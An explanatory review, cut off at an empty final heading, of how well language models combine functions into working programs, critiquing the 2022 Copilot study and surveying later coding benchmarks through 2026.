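# Limits of language models in combining functions into working programs, and the need for expert review

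## What does combining functions involve, and how is it tested?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how text continues. Much of that text is source code, so a model can also write code for a task that a person describes in words. Almost every useful program consists of many parts that have to fit together, so a model may write each part correctly and still produce a program that gives wrong answers.

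### Functions, contracts and tests

A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. Programmers call it a method when it belongs to a class, which is a bundle of data and code. For example, the function `incr_list` takes a list of numbers and adds 1 to each, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. It comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing code.

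A function's contract consists of the conditions its inputs must meet and the guarantees about its output. For example, the Kotlin programming language has a ready-made function, *binarySearch*, that quickly finds a value in a list. According to its documentation, the list must be in ascending order, "otherwise the result is undefined". This means that if the list is out of order, the function may return anything, including a believable wrong answer, and need not raise an error.

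A unit test is a small automatic check that a piece of code gives the expected output for a given input. One test for `incr_list` runs it on [1, 2, 3] and compares the result with [2, 3, 4]. HumanEval has 7.7 such tests per problem on average, and a solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

The usual score for a model is pass@1, the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt, as judged by tests. Since a model can give a different answer each time, Chen and colleagues drew 200 solutions per problem and counted how many were correct. If c of n solutions pass, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen solutions passes is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1 this is c/n. Codex scored 28.8% on average, but its chance of solving a problem in one attempt varied widely. It was 0.9 for `incr_list` and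 0.005 for a problem that asked for a function to undo the scrambling done by another function.

Code can be correct and still too slow. Time complexity is how the number of steps in an algorithm grows with the size n of its input. Looking through a list item by item takes up to n steps, written O(n). *Binary search algorithm* explains that binary search halves the remaining list at every step and so takes O(log n) steps. For a million items, that is about 20 steps if the list is already sorted. Sorting takes O(n log n) steps with a good general-purpose method, so sorting a million items to look up one takes more steps than checking them one by one.

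Complexity also depends on what the parts pass to each other. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems made by joining existing ones, describes a stage that takes O(n log n) steps on its own. If the stage before it turns n items into n² items, the same code takes O(n² log n) steps.

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and tests, and revise its code over many steps. In one of Fang and colleagues' tasks, the agent receives a code repository, a command line and the names of several failing tests. It has to change the source until every test passes, without editing the tests.

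### Three ways in which parts combine

The simplest way to combine functions is for one to call another or take another's output as its input. For example, a program might read a file, extract the dates, sort them and print the earliest. Fang and colleagues build such chains automatically by linking two functions whenever one returns a type of value that the other accepts. But matching types do not guarantee that the chain will work. The second function may need a list of whole numbers in ascending order, and a shuffled list has the same type.

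Functions can also depend on each other without any call between them, because they share data or because their code is in the same file. If one function stores prices in cents and another reads them as dollars, the prices will be wrong even though each function may be correct on its own. Fang and colleagues give an example of shared code from python-tabulate, a library that prints tables. One bug shifts the column headers when the table has a named index, and another invents headers for an empty table. Both repairs change the same function, so a careless fix for one bug can interfere with the fix for the other.

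In the remaining case, which can arise within a single function, several requirements apply to the same code, and a solution can meet some while breaking others. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to compute the n-th Fibonacci number with a `for` loop. A version that calls itself instead of looping returns the right numbers and passes the functional tests, but it breaks the user's instruction to use a loop. Real requests combine conditions like this, such as a maximum line length, a particular documentation style and a ban on certain library calls.

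*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) draws on an existing classification that separates "And" tasks, where all conditions must hold together, from "Chain" tasks, where steps follow in order. Its own experiments use "And" tasks and score them in two ways. The first score averages over the rules, so a program that obeys five of six style rules gets five sixths of the credit. The second gives credit only when the program obeys every rule, so the same program gets nothing. The choice of score therefore makes a great difference to how capable a model appears.

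Ordinary software work mixes all three. A new feature typically calls existing functions, changes a file that other features use, and has to follow the project's conventions.

### A sort and a search

Suppose a games website wants to list its players' scores from highest to lowest, and also to check whether a given score is on the list. A programmer, or a model, writes two functions in the Python language:

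```python
def sort_scores(scores):
    return sorted(scores, reverse=True)

def find(items, target):
    low, high = 0, len(items) - 1
    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return mid
        if items[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid - 1
    return None
```

The sort does what the website needs. Given [3, 9, 1, 7], it returns [9, 7, 3, 1]. The search is a correct binary search for ascending lists. Given [1, 3, 7, 9] and the target 9, it returns position 3 (Python counts positions from 0). Both functions pass their unit tests.

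Now the program sorts the scores and searches the result for 9. The search begins near the middle of [9, 7, 3, 1], at position 1, and finds 7. Since 7 is less than 9, and larger values lie to the right in an ascending list, it discards everything up to and including position 1, which removes the 9. It then checks 3 and 1, which are also too small, and returns `None`. This result wrongly indicates that 9 is absent, and the program gives no warning and doesn't crash.

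The program misses three of the four scores on the list, but testing the two functions together would reveal this only if the test searched for one of those three. A search for 7 succeeds because 7 happens to be where the search starts, and a search for 4 correctly reports that 4 is absent. A tester who tried only 7 and 4 would not notice the problem.

It is also hard to say which function contains the bug. Sorting in ascending order would fix the search but reverse the website's ranking. Reversing the comparison inside `find` would also fix the search, but it would break any other part of the program that passes `find` an ascending list. A third option is to search a reversed copy of the list, which requires making the copy and converting the position that the search returns. Whoever chooses among these fixes has to know what the rest of the program relies on, and neither function contains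 that information.

Programmers run into this mismatch. In *Make clarifications for binary_search API*, non-descriptive (2024), a user of the programming language Rust, described searching [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] for 5 with Rust's built-in binary search and not finding it. The documentation required a "sorted" list, and a descending list is sorted in the everyday sense, so the user suggested adding the word "ascending". Another participant objected that a programmer may define a type of number whose comparison rule runs backwards, in which case the descending list is in order and the search works. The objection seems right, and it clarifies the requirement that the list must follow the same comparison rule as the search. This requirement applies to two functions together, so a test of either one alone can miss a violation.

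### The independence baseline

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a task has many parts, even if the parts never interfere with each other. If a model gets each of N parts right independently with probability p, it gets them all right with probability p^N, the independence baseline. For ten parts at 95% each, the baseline is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Success on each part | 2 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts | 50 parts |
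|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

If a model solves 95% of single problems and its errors are independent, it should solve about 60% of ten-part problems. A score of 60% therefore shows no special weakness at combining, while a score of 30% means that combining the parts causes additional errors. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a study of small models, formally defines two number-manipulating skills as interfering if accuracy on the pair falls significantly below the product of the separate accuracies in at least two repetitions of the training.

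The baseline compares averages, but researchers can also examine individual tasks. Fang and colleagues call it an interference error when a model solves every part of a task separately but fails the combined task. Research on question answering uses a similar measure, the "compositionality gap", which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of examples where a model gets both steps right but not their combination. For instance, a model may name the author of a book and give that author's year of birth, yet answer wrongly when asked directly for the birth year of the book's author.

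The assumption of independence may not hold, because tasks differ in difficulty, which tends to push results above the baseline. Suppose the model always solves every part of half of all ten-part tasks, and solves each part of the other tasks 90% of the time. The average per part is still 95%, but the model now completes about 67% of the tasks instead of 60%.

Repeated attempts at one task show the same effect on a larger scale. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the model would have completed about 2% of tasks all eight times (0.61^8). The actual figure was probably higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

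Research on long tasks has undergone a similar correction. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might face a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. On that model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks about 20 minutes long. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) adds that comparing across tasks cannot distinguish such a decline from differences in the tasks' difficulty.

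So a score above p^N does not prove that a model combines parts well. A score clearly below p^N is more informative, provided that p comes from the same or comparable parts, because uneven difficulty usually raises the score relative to p^N. Even then, the score alone does not show why the model fell short. In the repair tasks of Fang and colleagues, the agent has to trace several bugs from one list of failing tests, without knowing how many bugs there are. Combining the bugs creates this difficulty, but it is a different problem from repairs that conflict with each other.

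### From code completion to agents

In 2021 and 2022, code models worked like autocomplete. The programmer typed a description or the first lines of a function, and a tool such as GitHub Copilot, which ran on a descendant of Codex, supplied the rest without running the code. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews the field, describes the systems that followed. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) generated up to millions of candidate programs for a problem and discarded those that failed the example tests. Later systems ran a program, returned the error messages to the model and asked for a corrected version, a loop that then became standard in agents. Fang and colleagues describe HumanEval, an early test, as effectively saturated, with leading models scoring above 90%, so evidence about how well models combine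 functions now has to come from harder tasks.

### Two claims

The claim that models combine functions poorly dates back to Codex. Chen and colleagues asked Codex to write programs that chained simple text operations, such as converting to lower case or removing every third character, and found that the pass rate fell exponentially as the chain grew. They remarked that a human programmer who can implement a chain of two should manage one of any length. The comparison is fair, but independent errors on each operation would also produce an exponential fall, so the shape of the curve alone cannot establish that models are poor at combining functions.

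The same paper makes an early version of the claim that experts must review code written by models. Chen and colleagues warned that Codex could suggest code that looked right but didn't do what the user intended. They thought this danger was especially serious for novices, and called for qualified people to check the code before running it. A 2022 study of Copilot on basic algorithms addressed both the need for expert review and the difficulty of combining functions. Whether models still combine functions poorly is a separate question from whether their code still needs expert review, because a model could become good at combining functions and still make errors that only an expert would notice.

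## What did the 2022 study of Copilot on basic algorithms find?

The study that addressed both claims is *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* (Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Polytechnique Montréal and York University in Canada. They tested Copilot on textbook algorithms and five assignments from a Python programming course. Copilot solved most of the problems at least some of the time, but many of its suggestions were wrong, and its results changed a great deal within a month. The researchers concluded that it had trouble combining several functions, and that it could help expert developers but harm a project if novices relied on it. The conclusion about combining functions rests largely on a single assignment, and unclear instructions explain much of the failure there.

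### How the researchers tested Copilot

The first part of the study used 21 tasks based on *Introduction to Algorithms*, a standard university textbook. Eight tasks each asked for a different way of sorting a list. Four concerned binary search trees, five concerned graphs (networks of linked points), and four concerned a scheduling problem called activity selection. The book sometimes takes pages to describe a problem, and earlier work had found that long descriptions made code models less accurate. One researcher therefore wrote short summaries, and two others checked them. Rewording the problems also made Copilot less likely to repeat a solution from its training data.

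The researchers gave Copilot each task in two trials, 30 days apart. Each trial consisted of three attempts, which produced up to ten suggestions each, for a total of up to 30 per task. The correct ratio is the share of those suggestions that were correct.

To count as correct, a suggestion had to pass unit tests and use the algorithm that the prompt described. Two of the researchers read the code to check the second condition, because every sorting method gives the same output. If the prompt described selection sort, for example, code that just called Python's built-in `sorted` did not count. A low correct ratio can therefore mean that the code sorted wrongly or that it sorted correctly by another method, and the published percentages do not separate the two.

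### Sorting, trees and graphs

| Tasks | Published average, first trial | Published average, second trial | Average over all tasks, first trial | Average over all tasks, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (8) | 51.42% | 34.77% | 45.0% | 17.4% |
| Search trees (4) | 81.86% | 54.76% | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| Graphs (5) | 74.27% | 100% | 74.3% | 40.0% |
| Activity selection (4) | none given | none given | 5.7% | 4.2% |

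The published averages leave out any task that had no correct suggestion in that trial. For example, the figure of 34.77% covers only four of the eight sorting methods, and it falls to 17.4% if the other four count as zero. The effect is larger for graphs. In the second trial, all suggestions were correct for two graph tasks and none were for the other three, so the average is 100% over those two tasks but 40% over all five.

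Results for individual tasks varied more between the two trials than the averages did. For bubble sort, a sorting method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, all the suggestions were correct in the first trial and none in the second. Eight of the 21 tasks went from at least one correct suggestion to none. Only three tasks scored 100% in both trials.

Copilot's makers may have changed the product during the 30 days. The researchers could not check, because its code and training data are secret. Chance may also have affected the results more than the number of suggestions implies, because many suggestions were near copies of each other, and thirty near copies provide little more evidence than a few independent answers. The correct bubble sorts in the first trial had an average similarity of 0.93, on a scale where 1 means two programs have the same structure.

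The paper's results for bubble sort are also inconsistent. The results table shows that Copilot produced code in all three attempts of the second trial, but according to the table's caption, it gave no response. According to the text, Copilot responded fully for seven sorting methods in that trial, which matches the table. So Copilot probably did write code for bubble sort, but all of it was wrong.

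A heap sort program first arranges the list as a heap, a structure that keeps the largest item at the top, and then repeatedly removes the top item to build the sorted list. In the first trial, Copilot produced code in one of the three attempts, and none of it was correct. In the second, it produced code in every attempt, and about one suggestion in eleven was correct. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to write both the heap and the sort.

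That may be right, but selection sort is much simpler and scored only about 14% in both trials. The wording of its prompt may partly explain the low score. The prompt described a function that repeatedly finds the smallest unsorted item and puts it at the beginning of the sorted list. With [3, 1, 2], this produces [1], then [2, 1], then [3, 2, 1], which is in descending order, although the prompt also referred to ascending order.

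Bucket sort provides a plainer example of parts that did not fit together. It distributes the items among several groups, sorts each group and joins the results. In the second trial, some suggestions called a quick sort function to sort the groups, but the program did not contain that function.

The results for binary search trees support the opposite conclusion. In a binary search tree, all values to the left of a node are smaller than the node's value, and all values to the right are larger. The researchers first asked Copilot for the basic structure, with functions to insert, delete and find values. They then asked for functions to find the smallest and largest values, list all the values in order, and find a node's successor, which is the next larger value. At each stage, Copilot was supposed to use the code it had already written.

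Every suggestion Copilot made for the last function, the successor, was correct in both trials, while its suggestions for the basic structure scored 62% in the first trial and 36% in the second. This is evidence against a general inability to build on existing functions, which should have made scores fall from one stage to the next. Copilot did sometimes ignore existing functions. Some of its functions for listing the values repeated the code for finding the smallest and largest values and then never used it.

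In the graph tasks, some of Copilot's early code worked only if the nodes had whole numbers as names, so a node called "A" made the program fail. Later functions relied on this code and inherited the fault. The researchers still counted the code as correct because it worked in normal use, so the graph scores would have been lower under a stricter rule. A reviewer who read only one of the later functions could have found nothing wrong with it.

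The researchers also recorded whether the correct code was efficient. Nearly every time a task had a correct suggestion, at least one correct suggestion had the best possible time complexity. This standard is lenient, since one efficient program among 30 suggestions is enough to meet it. For some sorting methods, every correct program meets it, since the researchers acknowledge that any correct bubble sort or heap sort has the usual complexity for that method.

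### Activity selection

In activity selection, each activity has a start time and an end time, and the program has to find the largest set of activities that do not overlap. The researchers asked Copilot for three parts in turn: a class to represent an activity, a function to compare two activities, and a function to add an activity to a set if it did not clash with the others. A fourth prompt asked for everything at once, and Copilot gave no correct solution to it in either trial.

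Copilot also gave no correct solution for the class alone, so its apparent failure to combine the parts is not evidence that combining them adds difficulty. When one part has a success rate of zero, the independence baseline for the whole is also zero.

The class failed because Copilot's code never checked that start and end times were whole numbers between 0 and 24, as the prompt required. The researchers also faulted the comparison function for failing when its inputs were not activities, but the prompt they quote does not ask for that check, and many programmers would leave it out.

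The text and the table are inconsistent for both functions. According to the text, Copilot correctly implemented the description of the comparison, but the table lists a correct ratio of 9.52% in the first trial and 0% in the second. For adding an activity, Copilot could not write the necessary code however detailed the description was, according to the text, but the table lists 13.33% and 16.67%. The scores for these two functions are therefore weak evidence.

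### The task that needed three functions

The conclusion that Copilot struggles to combine functions comes mainly from the second part of the study, which used five student assignments. According to *Benchmarking Educational Program Repair* (Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues, 2024), this dataset contains 4,225 submissions from 361 students at the National University of Singapore. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues collected 50 Copilot suggestions per assignment, ten from each of five attempts.

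One assignment starts with a list of possible birthdays. It asks for three functions, called `unique_day`, `unique_month` and `contains_unique_day`, which together help to work out whether a month or a day identifies a single birthday. The following code is one way to write them:

```python
def unique_day(day, birthdays):
    return [b[1] for b in birthdays].count(day) == 1

def unique_month(month, birthdays):
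    return [b[0] for b in birthdays].count(month) == 1

def contains_unique_day(month, birthdays):
    return any(b[0] == month and unique_day(b[1], birthdays)
               for b in birthdays)
```

Suppose the possible birthdays are January 1, January 2 and March 1. The only unique day is 2 and the only unique month is March, because each occurs once. January is the only month that contains a unique day. The third function can check whether a month contains a unique day by calling the first function, so the task involves a small amount of composition.

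None of Copilot's 50 suggestions was correct, while 40% of the student submissions were. Copilot tried to solve the whole problem in one function, but the tests called three functions by name, so a program with only one function would fail even if it solved the problem. The 0% score shows that Copilot did not follow the instruction to write three functions, but not whether it could have made three functions work together.

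The researchers then described each function separately. They put the first description at the top of a file, accepted Copilot's first suggestion, added the next description below it, and continued until the file contained all three functions. Over 50 repetitions, `unique_day` was correct in 88% of the files, `unique_month` in 0% and `contains_unique_day` in 40%. Some versions of the third function called the first. But because `unique_month` was always wrong, dividing up the task still produced no complete solution.

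The researchers found the same error in every faulty version of `unique_month`. The tests represented a birthday as a pair with the month first, such as ("January", "1"), but Copilot's code treated the second item as the month. The prompt had not specified the order. When the researchers added one of the unit tests to the prompt as an example, the correct ratio rose from 0% to 91%.

The prompt was partly unclear because it allowed the day and month in either order. To be correct, `unique_day` normally has to take the second item as the day, and it was correct in 88% of the files. In most files, then, one function treated the second item as the day and the next function treated it as the month. Each guess was reasonable by itself, but the two could not both be right.

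The third function had a different problem. Its prompt asked whether only one birthday existed "with that month and day", but the function receives a month and no day. *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reprints a student's answer that shows these inputs. A model that had only the sentence, without knowing its intended meaning, might well misread it. The score of 40% therefore reflects an unclear description as well as any difficulty in using one function inside another.

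The study does not report how often all three functions were correct in the same file. If the added example left the other two rates unchanged, the figure must be between 19% and 40%. The upper limit is the lowest of the three success rates. The lower limit applies if no two functions fail in the same file, because 12%, 9% and 60% of the files would then fail. If errors were independent, the figure would be about 32% (0.88 × 0.91 × 0.40). Without the actual figure, readers cannot tell whether Copilot did better or worse than its separate scores would predict.

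The students' 40% is not a fair comparison either. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues checked a fifth of the student submissions and found none that assumed the wrong order for the month and day. They suspected that the lecturer had explained the format to the class. If so, the students had the same information that raised Copilot's score on `unique_month` from 0% to 91%.

Chen and colleagues' experiment with chained text operations gives better evidence that the same family of models has trouble combining functions, because its prompts fully specified the task. Each additional operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. Independent errors would produce such a drop if Codex performed each operation correctly only a third to half of the time. If it did better than that on single operations, combining them caused extra errors.

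Chen and colleagues also asked Codex to take four numbers, x, y, z and w, add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four. The request is unambiguous and each step is trivial. Codex changed x and y correctly, but it left w as it was and returned the product of only z and w.

Tian and colleagues stated in 2023 that ChatGPT and Codex could both complete all five student assignments, but they gave no counts or prompts. They also asked ChatGPT to repair students' faulty programs. Its success rate was lowest on the birthday assignment, at 45.5% of attempts. The birthday programs were also the longest, at 28 lines compared with 7 to 11 for the other assignments, so the low rate could be due to their length, the number of functions, or both.

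### Copilot and the students

Across the five assignments, the average correct ratio was 0.35 for Copilot's suggestions and 0.59 for the students' submissions. The table gives the results for each assignment. Its first column covers the top suggestion from each of Copilot's five attempts.

| Assignment | Copilot, first suggestions | Copilot, all 50 suggestions | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find where a value belongs in a sorted list | 60% | 36% | 57% |
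| Write the three birthday functions | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Remove duplicates from a list | 100% | 56% | 64% |
| Sort people by age, oldest first | 0% | 14% | 54% |
| Return the k largest numbers in order | 100% | 76% | 79% |
| Average | 52% | 35% | 59% |

Copilot's first suggestions were better than the rest. Without the birthday assignment, which had an unclear prompt, they average 65%, about the same as the students' 64%. That comparison uses only 20 suggestions, but it shows that Copilot's disadvantage depends on which suggestions are counted and on that one assignment.

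Copilot's results on the sorting assignment depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When asked for a list in which "older people are at the front", Copilot usually sorted from youngest to oldest. When the researchers asked for "descending order" instead, the correct ratio rose from 14% to 79%. The 14% figure is uncertain because other passages of the study give 8%, which fits the published average of 0.35. With 14%, the average would be 0.36.

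In one respect, the comparison unfairly favors Copilot. The assignment on the k largest numbers forbade Python's built-in functions `sort` and `sorted`, but Moradi Dakhel and colleagues report that all of Copilot's correct solutions used them. These solutions passed because the tests checked only the output. If the researchers had applied the stricter rule from the first part of the study, Copilot would have scored 0% on this assignment and its overall average would have been about 0.20. A minority of students also broke the rule, so the students' average would have fallen somewhat too.

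The students also had more chances to correct themselves. The 361 students made 4,225 submissions, an average of more than two each per assignment, and Tian and colleagues explain that the tests were there to give them feedback. Copilot received no such feedback. However, students' failed attempts lowered the correct ratio even if they later succeeded, so the share of students who eventually solved an assignment may have been well above 59%.

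Asking Copilot for more suggestions did not always produce different solutions. In the assignment on removing duplicates, it gave 28 correct solutions, but only two were distinct, ignoring comments and variable names. A sample of 22 correct student solutions contained 21 distinct ones. A programmer looking through Copilot's list for a better alternative would have found mostly copies, and those printed in the study use a slow method.

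Copilot's faulty solutions were easier to fix overall than the students'. The researchers used a program called Refactory, which matches a faulty solution with the most similar correct one and changes the parts that differ. It repaired 95% of Copilot's faulty solutions and 89% of the students'. The average repair took 4.94 seconds for Copilot's code and 6.48 seconds for the students'. In two of the five assignments, however, Refactory repaired a larger share of the students' programs. Some of Copilot's mistakes were tiny, such as writing "greater than" where the program needed "greater than or equal to".

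These figures are weak evidence of how hard the mistakes are to find. Refactory is given a program already known to be faulty and a correct solution to compare it with. A programmer who asks Copilot for code usually doesn't know whether the result is faulty and has no correct solution to check it against. A single wrong symbol is quick to correct once noticed, but it may be harder to notice than errors throughout a program.

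### Experts and novices

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues concluded that Copilot could be an asset for expert developers, who can recognise and reject its faulty or inefficient suggestions. They thought it could become a liability for people unfamiliar with the problem or with good coding practice. About two thirds of its suggestions for the student assignments were wrong, so someone or something had to check the code.

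But the study did not test whether experts would catch these mistakes or novices would miss them. The researchers collected Copilot's suggestions themselves, without having participants use it, and compared them with programs that students had written years earlier. They recommended experiments with human participants as future work. Their conclusion about experts and novices is plausible, but they inferred it from Copilot's errors without direct evidence of how people review its code.

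*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), a later experiment, did observe students using Copilot. They added features to existing programs and passed an average of 6.30 tests with Copilot and 4.20 without it. So a tool that makes mistakes can still help inexperienced programmers. The result doesn't show whether they would notice a mistake that the tests didn't cover, the danger that concerned Moradi Dakhel and colleagues.

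The Copilot of 2022 was also a very early product. It was based on Codex, which Moradi Dakhel and colleagues describe as having up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 159 gigabytes of code in its training data. By November 2026, Copilot's command-line tool could run models from several companies. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested 18 of them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. Each model solved between 64% and 89.4% of the problems.

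## Do newer models write correct basic algorithms and data structures?

The best models of late 2026 solve more than 90% of standard algorithm problems on the first attempt. A programmer can expect working code from them for a sorting function, a binary search or a search tree in a common language, which was not true of Copilot in 2022. The models still make errors when a task differs in some detail from a textbook problem it resembles, or when a data structure has to keep many parts consistent.

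### Sorting, searching, trees and graphs

*Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (Zhang and Kothari, 2025) tested six models on 944 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The problems came from much the same families as those in the 2022 study. They covered sorting, binary search, trees and greedy algorithms, which make the best-looking choice at each step (activity selection is a standard example). Each model had one attempt per problem in each of five languages. In Python, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3% of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 86.6%, and Llama 3.3, the weakest model, solved 54.8%. Only 158 of the problems were in LeetCode's "easy" category, so most were harder than a textbook exercise.

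Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 99 LeetCode problems in seven languages, split evenly between easy, medium and hard. Twelve of the 13 models passed more than 90% of their attempts. The researchers also set ten longer programs, and about 95% of all attempts across both sets were correct (9,455 of 9,919).

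Neither study reused the 2022 prompts. LeetCode checks only a program's output and speed, whereas the 2022 researchers checked which algorithm it used. More lenient marking may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it, because Copilot's code for the student assignments passed ordinary tests only about a third of the time.

Models wrote graph algorithms less reliably in 2025. Barati Nia, Dindoost and Bader (2025), in *Evaluating Efficiency and Novelty of LLM-Generated Code for Graph Analysis*, gave eight models a graph library written in C and asked for new functions that would work with it. One function had to find the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split a graph. To succeed, the code had to compile, pass every test and finish in reasonable time. Claude Sonnet 4 in its extended mode succeeded on five of six tasks, while ChatGPT o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on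 one each. In a separate test, the models received working programs that counted triangles (groups of three nodes all linked to each other) and had to write a faster one. Three of the eight new programs gave wrong counts.

### Tasks that every model failed

Average scores don't show which tasks remain difficult. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave six models one attempt at each of 865 tasks from four benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python exercises. The LiveCodeBench tasks were competition problems from early 2025, and BigCodeBench-Hard requires code that uses external libraries.

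| Benchmark | Tasks | Failures, best model | Failures, worst model | Tasks all six models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| MBPP | 378 | 9 | 32 | 2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 54 | 110 | 35 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 101 | 114 | 76 |

The researchers inspected the 114 tasks that all six models failed and found four recurring errors. A task could involve more than one error because each model wrote different code. In 67 tasks, a model chose a suitable approach but left out some of the steps or got them wrong. In 45, a model solved a different kind of problem from the one in the prompt. Wrongly formatted output contributed to failures in 42 tasks, and mishandling of unusual inputs contributed to failures in 29.

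The complexity of the correct solution did not explain most of this. Tasks that required longer solutions with more branches had more failures on LiveCodeBench, but the researchers found no significant relationship on the other three benchmarks.

Some of the tasks were faulty. Sharifloo and colleagues attribute many failures on BigCodeBench-Hard to vague prompts and tests that required unstated details, such as particular column names in a file. They do not say how many tasks had this problem, so the share of the 114 failures that reflects a real weakness is unknown. The model rankings suggest that the problem is substantial, because Llama 3.3 had the most failures on HumanEval but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard. One task involved going through the addresses in a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4 failed because it skipped two special addresses, as programmers normally do, while Llama passed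 because it included every address, as the prompt literally required.

### Two programming courses

In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) tested nine models on homework from a second-year OCaml course at McGill University in Canada. OCaml has far less public code for models to learn from than Python or Java. Each model answered ten assignments five times, with all the tasks of an assignment in a single prompt. A solution reached "mastery" only if it passed every test, used the technique that the assignment required and contained no superfluous code.

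| Model | Mastery | Code did not compile |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 40.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 67.9% |

The study reports an average of 52.6%, although the nine scores in its table average 50.1%. Both averages include capable models as well as very small ones whose code often didn't compile.

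The models did best on short exercises in basic techniques, such as simple recursion, where a function calls itself. They did slightly worse on advanced techniques such as continuations, in which a function receives another function that determines what happens next. The hardest exercises involved writing parts of a programming language, such as an interpreter, which runs programs, or type inference, which works out what kind of value each expression produces. Mastery was two to three times as common on the basic exercises as on the hardest ones, which the two weakest models never mastered. Some solutions also broke an assignment's explicit rules. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes used a forbidden technique.

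The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) tested five somewhat newer systems, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on assessments from a first-year Java course in Estonia. All five scored above the student average and often earned full marks on the longer programs. They still made mistakes with interfaces and abstract classes, which specify methods that other classes must supply, and occasionally wrote code that did not compile.

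### Working through data structures by hand

A model may be able to write a data structure without being able to work out what it does. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the second ability with DSR-Bench, a set of 4,140 problems on 20 data structures. Most problems require no code. The model reads a description of a structure and a list of operations, such as adding 49 to a queue then removing the front item, and must give the final result.

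GPT-5, the best of 13 models, solved 79% of the main problems. It made no mistakes with queues or ordinary binary search trees, but solved only 76% of the problems on red-black trees and 61% of those on heaps. A red-black tree is a search tree whose nodes are labeled red or black, with rules about the labels that keep the tree short and searches fast. On a harder set of problems, GPT-5 solved 46%.

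These scores underestimate what the models can do with code. He and colleagues let six models write a Python program and ran it for them. Every model's average score on seven data structures rose, in one case from 0.40 to 0.95. When the models had to write a program and work out its result without running it, their scores hardly changed. Running the code therefore matters, and coding agents can do that.

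### Algorithms with a proof

Tests check a limited number of inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input the specification allows. For a sorting function, the specification might require the output to be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 77 classical algorithms with machine-checked proofs in three languages. GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on 42.9% of them in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, 11.7% in Verus and 11.7% in Lean. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

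Results in Lean improved within months. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same 77 algorithms, with up to $30 and three hours per task. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39.0% when it received only the task and the Lean tools, and 48.1% when it first planned the program and proof together. In one case, this method produced a deletion function for a type of red-black tree, along with a proof that it was correct, in about 34 minutes. The agents had better tools than the models in the earlier study, so newer models account for only part of the gain.

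A model that fails these tasks may still have written a correct program that it could not prove correct, but the results do show which algorithms are hardest to prove. According to *WybeCoder* (2026), leading models often wrote and proved bubble sort, insertion sort and selection sort, but failed on in-place versions of quicksort, mergesort and heapsort. With human help, models can contribute to much larger proofs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) presents 37 verified algorithms, mainly on graphs, geometry and systems that move between states, in more than 74,000 lines of code.

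### The bugs that remain

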